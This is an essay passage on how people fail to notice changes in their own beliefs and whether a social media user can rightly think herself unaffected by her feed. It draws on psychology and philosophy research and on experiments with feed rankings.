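Douglas and Sutton's participants missed most of their own change because they misremembered where they had started. Wolfe and Williams tested this kind of memory over a longer period in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (2018). At the start of a semester, American students rated from 1 to 9 how much they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. The researchers invited back students who had answered 1 to 3 or 7 to 9, and 245 took part in two experiments six to eleven weeks later.

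Each student read a text of about 1,900 words presenting research on one randomly chosen side of the question. They gave their current belief, handed in the sheet, and then received a second sheet with instructions to circle the number they had chosen at the start of the semester. In the table, 1 is the most extreme form of the view a student started with, and 5 means unsure.

| Text | Belief at the start | Start as later remembered | Belief after reading |
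|---|---|---|---|
| Against their view, experiment 1 | 2.23 | 3.58 | 4.02 |
| Against their view, experiment 2 | 2.18 | 3.48 | 3.92 |
| For their view, experiment 1 | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| For their view, experiment 2 | 2.33 | 2.75 | 2.65 |

Students who read a text that opposed their view changed their view by nearly 1.8 points but thought they had changed it by about 0.4, so they noticed about a quarter of the change. Part of the change was not due to the text, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time. Even students who read a text they agreed with became slightly less extreme. Subtracting that group's change leaves about 1.4 points, of which the first group noticed roughly a third.

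Ordinary forgetting cannot explain the result either. After two months, many students would have had to guess which number they had circled, but this was equally true of both groups, and those who read a text against their view misremembered by about 1.3 points, compared with 0.4 for the others. The students had also just written down their current belief, which might have influenced their answer about the old one. But when Wolfe and his colleagues varied the order of the two questions in later research, it made no difference.

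The researchers tested how well students recognised sentences from the text and how much of its content they could reproduce. Neither measure of understanding predicted how accurately students remembered their earlier belief. A reader can apparently follow an argument closely, accept it, and still think that she more or less agreed with it all along.

Jarrett (2017) cautions in *We're surprisingly unaware of when our own beliefs change*, a summary for The Psychologist, that the results might differ for extreme or deeply held beliefs. The students' answers were near the ends of the scale, so their beliefs were not moderate in that sense. But few of them can have had children, and Wolfe and Williams chose the topic partly because they expected students to be fairly uncommitted. Dana has voted for one party for years and might remember her opinion of the other party better than the students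 remembered their earlier beliefs. But American voters made the same mistake during the 2016 presidential campaign, when their memories of how they had felt about the candidates months earlier resembled their current feelings more than their original ones.

#### The classic experiment

In 1973, George Goethals and Richard Reckman reported an experiment with high school students on bussing, the practice of sending children to schools outside their neighbourhood to achieve racial integration. The students first gave their opinions in a survey. According to PsyBlog's *Our Secret Attitude Changes*, they returned a couple of weeks later to discuss the issue in small groups of people who agreed with one another. Each group also included someone working for the researchers, who argued strongly for the opposite view.

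The students tended to move towards that person's position. They recalled their original opinions as closer to their new views than to what they had said in the survey. Coming round to the side of an opponent they had just argued with was an obvious clue that their views had changed, but the students mostly missed it.

#### Assuming that one has stayed the same

The psychologist Michael Ross proposed an explanation in 1989. He suggested that people infer their past attitudes from what they think now and whether they believe such attitudes change, rather than recalling them directly. Someone who assumes that her attitudes are stable will therefore conclude that she used to think much as she does today. If Dana now rates her warmth toward the other party at 25 degrees and assumes that she has always felt this way, she will remember 25, even if she would have said 35 two years ago.

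This would also explain why the students in the gun study judged their classmates differently from themselves. They had no reason to assume that other people's opinions were stable, and they had just read a text plainly designed to change opinions. They may have reasoned that it must have changed their classmates' opinions, and adjusted their estimates of what their classmates had originally thought.

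Wolfe and Williams suggest another possibility, that people answer with whatever comes to mind most easily. After reading a long text on spanking, they remember its arguments more easily than the vague opinion they held at the start of the semester. Both explanations could be true, and the experiments can't separate them.

People make a similar mistake when they predict their own behaviour. *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) describes an experiment in which students estimated how likely they would be to help someone who had spilled a box of jigsaw pieces. They put their own likelihood at about 90%, whether alone or in a group of three, but expected other students to help 72% of the time when alone and 50% in a group. When the researchers staged the accident, 50% of people helped when alone and 23% in a group. The students overestimated how often everyone would help, but they predicted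 fairly well how much being in a group would affect other people, while expecting it to have no effect on themselves.

People can also think they have changed when they have not. In some experiments, people who read arguments on both sides of a controversy said their views had become more extreme, but researchers who measured their attitudes before and after reading mostly found no such shift. Wolfe and Williams think these reports of change may also reflect poor memory. If Dana said that social media had radicalised her, that claim would need checking too.

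### Why a feed should be harder to notice than a text

No experiment has compared how well people notice changes from a feed and from a single text, so this is an inference. In these experiments, a researcher gave students one text to read at a known time and asked them questions about it the same day. If they missed most of the change under those conditions, Dana is less likely to notice how a feed has changed her over several years.

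The change each day would be too small to notice. In Piccardi's experiment, a week of extra hostile posts made people about 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, or roughly a third of a degree per day. If Dana compares how she feels today with how she felt yesterday, she will correctly conclude that she feels about the same, and she could do this every day while her feelings changed a lot over time.

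She also has no clear starting point to measure from. She opened her account years ago and never wrote down what she thought of the other party then. If she tries to remember, she will probably start from her present opinion, as Ross's theory predicts. Even if she remembered perfectly, she would know only that she had changed, not why. Since opening the account, she has lived through several elections, changed jobs and lost touch with a friend who voted the other way, and any of these could be the reason.

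Finally, Dana can't see the posts that the ranking put too low in her feed for her to reach. If fifty supporters of the other party condemned the flood joke and none of their posts came near the top, her screen would look the same as if they had all kept quiet. Wolfe and Williams, by contrast, told their participants that the text would present one side of the issue, so a cautious reader could have allowed for the other side.

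There are some reasons to doubt the inference. A two-line joke is less persuasive than 1,900 words of research, so a feed may produce less change for people to miss. Several of the field experiments found no change in how people felt about the parties. Someone who opens an app every day also has many chances to notice a pattern in her own reactions. Finally, most users have heard that feeds can influence them, while the students had no such warning about the text. That knowledge might make some users more alert and lead others to blame their feeds for changes that began elsewhere.

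### What people can report

People may still know some things about themselves. Dunning thinks that they have privileged insight into feelings that other people can't see, such as doubt and anxiety. Dana's colleague could watch her put down her phone and have no idea that she was furious.

Piccardi's experiment supports the idea that people can tell how angry they are while scrolling. No instrument can check how angry a person really was, but participants reported more anger when hostile posts were added to their feeds and less when there were fewer.

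People can also say what they would rather not see, as Milli's participants did. They can answer from what they want now, without remembering what they were like before or guessing what caused any change.

Timing seems to matter a lot, since Piccardi's groups no longer differed when they looked back on the whole week. Participants may have forgotten, or a general question may have led them to recall their general impression of social media instead of the past seven days. Either way, a person who wants to know how her feed makes her feel would do better to ask herself while using it than at the end of the week.

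However, even if Dana is right about her anger, that would not help her judge how her view of the other party has changed. Suppose that last year she would have guessed that 20% of its supporters would enjoy the flood joke, and that she now guesses 50%. She can report her current guess, but to know that it rose by 30 points, she would need last year's figure, which she never recorded. The rise would have felt like learning what those people are like, rather than like anger.

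A person may say truthfully that she scrolls past political posts and rarely gets upset. She may still have formed an impression of how common such posts are, as people in Brady's experiments did after looking through a short feed of strangers' tweets.

### The experiment that is missing

An experiment could test this by combining Douglas and Sutton's questions with a randomly assigned feed. Participants would first rate the other party and estimate how many of its supporters hold a particular hostile view. They would then spend several weeks with a more hostile feed, a less hostile one or their usual one. Afterwards, they would answer the same questions again, recall their first answers, and say how much they thought they and the other participants had changed. Researchers could then compare the change people saw in themselves with the change the feeds had caused.

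No published experiment appears to have tested whether people can tell if what they read has changed them. Even Piccardi's survey had no question about whether participants themselves had changed. A study that already surveys people before and after would need only a few extra questions to test this.

Such a study would also need many participants. Suppose that a feed makes people two degrees colder on average and that they notice only half a degree of this. The researchers would have to detect a difference of 1.5 degrees between the actual change and the change people noticed. Piccardi's team had 1,256 participants across two parallel experiments, and could estimate the effect of seeing fewer hostile posts only to within about two degrees either way. Halving that uncertainty would take about four times as many people. Beliefs about how common a view is might be easier to study than warmth,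 because feeds seem to change them more, at least in simulations.

If Dana took part, became three degrees colder and said she hadn't changed, the researchers could use her earlier answers to show that she had, but not that the feed had caused it.

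## What would justify treating oneself as an exception?

Dana feels that her feed hasn't changed her, and she may be right. But her feeling is good evidence only if people whose feeds have changed them rarely feel the same way.

### The argument against the exception

The argument has four steps:

1. Ranked feeds change many users' views of other groups.
2. Most users whose views have changed don't notice, so they feel unaffected.
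3. Most users whose views haven't changed also feel unaffected.
4. Feeling unaffected is therefore weak evidence of being unaffected, and someone with nothing else to go on should think herself about as likely to be affected as other users are.

Suppose 1,000 people use a ranked feed, and it has changed how 600 of them see the other party. Of those 600, 80% feel unaffected, and so do 90% of the other 400.

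| | Feel unaffected | Feel affected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Not affected | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

Dana is one of the 840 people who feel unaffected, and the feed has affected 480 of them, or 57%. Without knowing how she felt, we would put her chance of being affected at 60%, so her feeling lowers it by only three points. Her feeling would be much better evidence if affected people usually noticed the effect. If only 20% of affected people felt unaffected, it would lower her chance from 60% to 25%.

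The argument doesn't show that Dana is probably affected. If the feed had changed only 200 of the 1,000 people, feeling unaffected would lower her chance of being affected from 20% to 18%. She would then probably be unaffected, but mainly because most people were. Feeling unaffected could even be evidence that she was affected, since some people believe they have changed when they haven't. If 30% of the unaffected users in the first example made that mistake, feeling unaffected would raise Dana's chance of being affected from 60% to 63%.

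The percentages are guesses, and the evidence for the steps is uneven. Experiments on simulated feeds and on Bluesky support the first step, but they measured average changes, which can't show how many people changed. The second step relies on experiments with texts, such as those by Douglas and Sutton, in which participants missed most of the change in their own attitudes. Nobody seems to have measured how often people feel unaffected by a feed when they are right. The conclusion holds as long as affected and unaffected people are about equally likely to feel unaffected.

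### Whether some people see much less of it

Dana might object that she isn't a typical user. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research on false and extremist posts and concluded that most people see few of them, while a small fringe seeks them out and sees many. In the second half of 2020, 6.3% of YouTube users accounted for 79.8% of exposure to extremist channels, nearly 60 times as much per person as other users. Around the 2016 US election, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites, about 400 times as much per person as everyone else.

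If outrage were this concentrated, most people could truthfully say that others see far more of it than they do. They would also have less reason to worry about its effects building up slowly, because Budak and colleagues point out that effects on attitudes tend to fade quickly unless exposure is frequent. Dana could then compare herself with light users instead of with everyone. If feeds affect 20% of light users, she should start from 20% rather than 60%.

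However, outrage is much more common than extremism. Fewer than one in ten YouTube viewers saw any video from an extremist channel in the autumn of 2020, while about half of the political tweets in Milli's chronological feeds expressed anger. The review also excludes the effects of divisive posts, which it lists as a separate possible harm. Exposure to outrage surely varies with how much politics a person reads, but probably not by a factor of 60.

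Dana would also need evidence that she is a light user. People seem to be poor judges of what is in their own feeds. Budak and colleagues cite a survey in which Americans estimated that 65% of the news they saw on social media was misinformation. During the 2016 campaign, untrustworthy sources made up 6.7% of the political links people saw on Twitter. The two figures measure different things, but that alone can't explain so large a gap.

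### Whether the effects are too small to matter

Dana might instead say that feeds barely affect anyone's feelings about politics, including hers. The field experiments partly support her. A week of altered posts on X changed people's warmth towards the other party by about two degrees on a 100-degree scale, and several longer experiments found no change.

But if small effects are typical, most other people can also say that they are barely affected, including the ones Dana feels sorry for. Suppose she thinks the feed has moved her by half a degree and the average user by ten, when it has moved both by two. She underestimates the effect on herself by 1.5 degrees and overestimates the effect on the average user by eight. Her main mistake would be thinking too little of other people's judgement.

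Dana could still be an exception if a few users account for most of the average change. Everyone else could then truthfully say that feeds had changed others and not them. But those few users would probably say the same, and Dana couldn't tell from how she felt whether she was one of them.

Small effects on warmth also don't mean that people's beliefs are accurate. Bluesky users greatly overestimated how common toxic political posts were, even with a chronological feed.

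### Whether this means doubting everything

A third objection is that if people can't detect their own biases, Dana can't trust her judgement about anything, including this argument. In *The bias paradox*, Mugg and Khalidi ask how people could tell that they were irrational, since they would have to rely on their own reasoning to find out.

Doubt about one's own reasoning doesn't have to extend to every way of checking it. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, uses the example of a pilot flying a small aircraft above 10,000 feet. She knows that a lack of oxygen at that height can impair her reasoning while it still feels sound, so she has reason to doubt her calculation of how much fuel is left. Repeating the calculation won't help if her brain is short of oxygen, but an oxygen detector would, because thin air doesn't impair it.

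Dana has specific reasons to doubt her estimate of how many people in the other party are cruel, because her feed is a skewed sample and people tend to overestimate such numbers. Those reasons don't apply to her belief that mocking people who have lost their homes is cruel, just as the pilot has no reason to doubt that she is in an aircraft.

#### Dismissing opponents as biased

Ballantyne is mainly concerned with people who dismiss those who disagree with them as biased. In one version, which he calls the Self-Exculpating Strategy, a person assumes that one side of a disagreement must be biased, is confident it isn't hers, and concludes that it must be the other. Someone who has heard of the bias blind spot can't just assume she is unbiased. She needs a reason that doesn't come from introspection.

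In another version, Dana points to something that could have biased her opponents, such as getting their politics from ranked feeds, but she gets hers that way too. She would also have to consider what might have corrected their views, such as a newspaper or a sensible relative, and Ballantyne doubts that people usually look for such things in their opponents. He concludes that people should be less confident in some of their controversial views, which is a much weaker claim than that they should give up all their beliefs.

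#### Evidence about people in general

Elga (2003), in *On overrating oneself... and knowing it*, discusses three possible excuses for ignoring evidence that most people overrate themselves. One is that the evidence is only statistical. Elga replies with the example of another pilot, who learns in mid-flight that altimeters tend to read too high. He should lower his estimate of his altitude, even though nobody has tested his altimeter. Likewise, averages from feed experiments can't show that Dana has changed, but they can affect how likely she should think it is that she has.

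A second excuse is that people judge themselves by different standards. Cautious drivers may call themselves excellent because they are safe, and fast drivers because they are decisive. Dana does something similar if she takes "falling for" rage bait to mean being persuaded by it. But Elga points out that people also overrate themselves when the standard is fixed, for example when they predict how soon they will recover from an illness.

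The third excuse is that the people in the studies were different from oneself. Elga answers that researchers have found the same illusions in varied groups, including college professors, 94% of whom said their work was above average. This excuse is more reasonable for feeds, because people's exposure differs, but Dana would still have to show that hers is low.

The altimeter example also shows that Dana can still use a guess she doubts. An altimeter that usually reads 500 feet too high is still useful, because the pilot can subtract 500 feet. If people like Dana overestimate how common hostile opinions are by 30 percentage points on average, and she guesses 50%, then 20% is a reasonable correction. This correction would make her less accurate if her first guess was right, but on average it would help people like her.

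Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, distinguish between being unreliable (not tracking the truth well) and being anti-reliable (tending to be wrong). They prove that a person can reasonably think herself mistaken only up to a point. For example, if Dana became convinced that most of her yes-or-no answers on some subject were wrong, she could reverse them all, and would then expect most of her new answers to be right.

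#### Reasoning well from a bad sample

The philosopher Thomas Kelly gives a further reason not to rely on introspection. In *Bias, norms, introspection, and the bias blind spot* (2023), he describes typical biases as systematic departures from a genuine norm, as when a referee keeps favouring one team. He argues that introspection is bound to be unreliable at detecting them, and that "even God" could not have made people who reliably detected their biases this way. In a talk, *Some Surprising Truths about Bias*, he also argues that a person's social environment can make her biased even if her mind is working perfectly.

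If that is right, Dana could draw sensible conclusions from the posts she sees and still be biased, because the bias would come from which posts she sees. Checking her reasoning would not reveal it.

A reviewer of Kelly's *Bias* objects in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that believing what misleading evidence supports is not bias. People who once thought the sun went round the earth, for example, were following their evidence. In Dana's case, this is partly a dispute about the word "bias", since her picture of the other party would be inaccurate either way. The objection matters more to whether she is at fault. Once she learns that the ranking favours provocative posts, that becomes part of her evidence, and she would be reasoning badly if she ignored it.

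*In Defense of Bias* (2025), Kelly's reply to other critics, acknowledges that the credibility of some of his claims depends on further empirical research.

The reviewer also invents a man called Truenorth, who has an inborn sense of direction but no evidence that he has it. At a party, guests blindfold him, spin him round and ask him to point north. He gets it right ten times in a row, but nobody tells him so. The reviewer thinks Truenorth still doesn't know he is pointing north, while Kelly's account implies that he does, because his ability is reliable and no accident. If the guests told him his score, he would have good reason to trust his sense of direction. On the reviewer's view, Dana might likewise be unaffected by her feed and still have no good reason to think so.

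### Evidence that could support an exception

Dana has no one to check her judgment for her, but she could keep a log of her feed, compare her estimates with surveys, or write down her views in advance.

#### A log of the feed

A log would let Dana compare the outrage in her ranked and chronological feeds, but a few dozen posts wouldn't be enough. If 30% of posts in the ranked feed and 20% in the chronological feed express outrage, samples of 100 from each would measure that 10-point difference with a margin of error of about 12 points. With 400 from each, the margin falls to about six points. Saving twenty posts from each feed every day would take her just under three weeks. Someone else should do the counting without knowing which feed a post came from, because Dana may see her own side's outrage as plain speaking.

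A log can show whether the ranking amplifies outrage for her and whether she is a light user, but not how the posts have affected her. Even if her feed were equally angry with and without the ranking, the ranking could still be responsible for some of that anger, because it may have led her to some of the accounts she now follows.

#### Estimates checked against surveys

To check her picture of the other party, Dana could take ten survey questions about what its supporters think and write down her guesses before looking up the results. If her guesses are off by an average of six points, and other people's guesses on the same questions by 25, she has good evidence that her picture is unusually accurate. This would be true even if her feed were full of outrage, since she might have allowed for that or learned what supporters think from other sources.

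The check works only with questions whose answers she doesn't already know. Surveys can be wrong too, and some people won't tell a pollster that they enjoyed a cruel joke. She should also make the same guesses about her own party, because someone who overestimates how common unpopular opinions are in every group has a different problem from someone who does so only for opponents.

A poor score wouldn't prove that the feed caused Dana's error, because people misjudged their opponents long before feeds existed. But Dana could correct the error without knowing its cause. In the third survey by Lee and colleagues, people who learned how few accounts post toxic comments became less gloomy about their fellow Americans.

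#### Views written down beforehand

Dana could avoid misremembering what she used to think by keeping a written record of how warmly she rates the other party, but the record wouldn't show why her rating had changed. An unchanged rating wouldn't prove that the feed had no effect either, because she might have become warmer without it.

She could experiment on herself by tossing a coin each week to decide which feed to use. Suppose her rating normally varies by about five degrees from week to week, and the ranked feed makes her two degrees colder. She would need about 100 weeks with each feed, or nearly four years in total, to have a good chance of detecting that difference. An effect of ten degrees could show up within about three months. The experiment could give her some reason to rule out a large effect but not a small one. But she would always know which feed she was using, and one week's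 effects might carry over into the next.

Each kind of evidence supports a different exception. If Dana scores well on the surveys, she can trust her picture of the other party more, but she can't conclude that her feelings are unchanged. None of the three kinds of evidence would show that her outrage at the flood joke is warranted.

### Teaching people about their blind spot

A remedy could make people more modest without making them more accurate. Elga describes trying to lower his opinion of himself after reading the research. He "mouthed the words" that he wasn't as good as he had thought, but the effect vanished as soon as he had to make dinner or see a friend. He eventually accepted that he would go back and forth, correcting for the bias when he reflected but not in everyday life. Dana could likewise admit that her feed might mislead her and forget it soon afterwards.

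In *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (2007), Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler found that participants gave more weight to their own thoughts than to their own behaviour when deciding whether they were biased, but did not judge others this way. According to Ballantyne, this blind spot about one's own bias tended to persist even when people had read or heard detailed reports of others' thoughts and believed them.

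Teaching people that introspection is unreliable seemed to work better than telling them that most people overrate themselves, which had changed few minds among Stanford students. Knowt's *The Introspection Illusion*, a set of study notes, describes an experiment in which students showed no bias blind spot after reading "Unaware of Our Unawareness", an article on how much behaviour is automatic. The difference may be that the article cast doubt on how the students judged themselves, instead of just telling them that other people get it wrong.

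But this change in how the students rated themselves and others doesn't show that they became less biased. If Dana rates her own vulnerability to feeds at 3 out of 10 and other people's at 7, she could close the gap by raising her own rating to 7. If the correct rating for both is 3, she would then be wrong about herself as well as about other people.

Training meant to improve people's decisions may do the least for those who need it most. Carnegie Mellon University describes research led by Irene Scopelliti in which people with a large blind spot were the most likely to ignore advice and the least likely to learn from training against bias. Ballantyne adds that one common technique, arguing against one's own first judgement, can backfire. The harder people try to think of opposing arguments, the more convinced they may become that they were right.

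### Unfollowing hyperpartisan accounts

Pronin says in Princeton Alumni Weekly that the most effective defence against bias is to limit exposure to information that could cause it. In a blind audition, a conductor can't favour players for how they look, whether or not he thinks he would. The nearest equivalent for a feed may be to remove some of the accounts that supply the outrage.

Steve Rathje and colleagues tested this on Twitter/X in two field experiments with 494 and 1,133 people, reported in *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity*. They gave some participants an incentive to unfollow hyperpartisan influencers. These participants' feelings towards the other party improved by 23.5% compared with the control group, and the effect lasted at least six months. They also engaged with more accurate news, were more satisfied with their feeds,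 and used the platform as actively as before.

A percentage can make the change sound larger than it was. If the control group's average warmth was 20 degrees, a 23.5% improvement would put those who unfollowed accounts at about 25. That gain of about 5 degrees would still be more than twice the effect of hiding hostile posts for a week in Piccardi's experiment. However, most of Piccardi's participants noticed nothing, whereas participants in the unfollowing experiment knew what they had unfollowed, and some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

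Jay Van Bavel, one of the researchers, writes in *Are a few people ruining the internet for the rest of us?* that those who kept their changed feeds still felt less animosity after 11 months. They had chosen to keep the change, so they may have been the ones who benefited most. He also writes that nearly half of the participants declined to follow the accounts again, but in PBS's *How a small but vocal minority of social media users distort reality* he says that most declined.

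The experiments improved people's feelings and the accuracy of the news they engaged with, but neither amounts to accurate beliefs about the other party. Dana could feel five degrees warmer toward that party and still think half its supporters would enjoy the flood joke. Still, unfollowing has a practical advantage over self-examination, because she wouldn't have to admit she was biased first, or remember the lesson every time she opened the app.

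People rarely unfollow accounts without prompting. Ashkinaze, Gilbert and Budak's *The Dynamics of (Not) Unfollowing Misinformation Spreaders* tracked about 900,000 followers of some 5,000 Twitter accounts that spread health misinformation. Only 0.52% unfollowed each month, or about 3% over the six-month study. Without prompting, Dana might also unfollow the wrong accounts first. Milli's participants minded attacks on their own side much more than attacks on the other side, so Dana might remove her opponents' angriest voices and keep her own side's.

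### Feeds built from what people say they want

Another approach is to rank posts by users' stated values instead of their predicted reactions. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that tried this, with 141 and 250 people. In the first, a questionnaire determined which values the ranking favoured, and in the second, participants set the values with on-screen controls. They then saw two versions of their own X feed and had to pick the one ranked by their values.

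People could tell the two feeds apart, though less easily when the ranking combined many values. Across 188 of the re-ranked feeds, the order of posts was, on average, almost uncorrelated with X's (Kendall's tau of 0.06). The two rankings put a given pair of posts in the same order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

These experiments tested whether people recognised their values in a feed, not whether the feed made their beliefs more accurate. A feed that suits someone's values could even mislead them. In Burton and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the arguments their own side liked best found them the most insightful but made less accurate forecasts.

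*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also relied on users' own ratings. In a study of 400 people, some answered an AI interviewer's questions about what they wanted to see on Bluesky. Of these, 48% preferred the feed based on the interview, 29% preferred one based on their own written description, and 23% had no preference.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared people's choices with an outside standard. The researchers asked 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 to put together a news feed, and judged its quality using source reliability ratings from the company NewsGuard. Participants had said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with low-quality posts. Their feeds were more reliable than one designed to maximise engagement, and participants found them more satisfying.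 But they were choosing for an invented person, which the researchers hoped would make them less anxious to look good. The study therefore doesn't show that they would choose the same posts for themselves.
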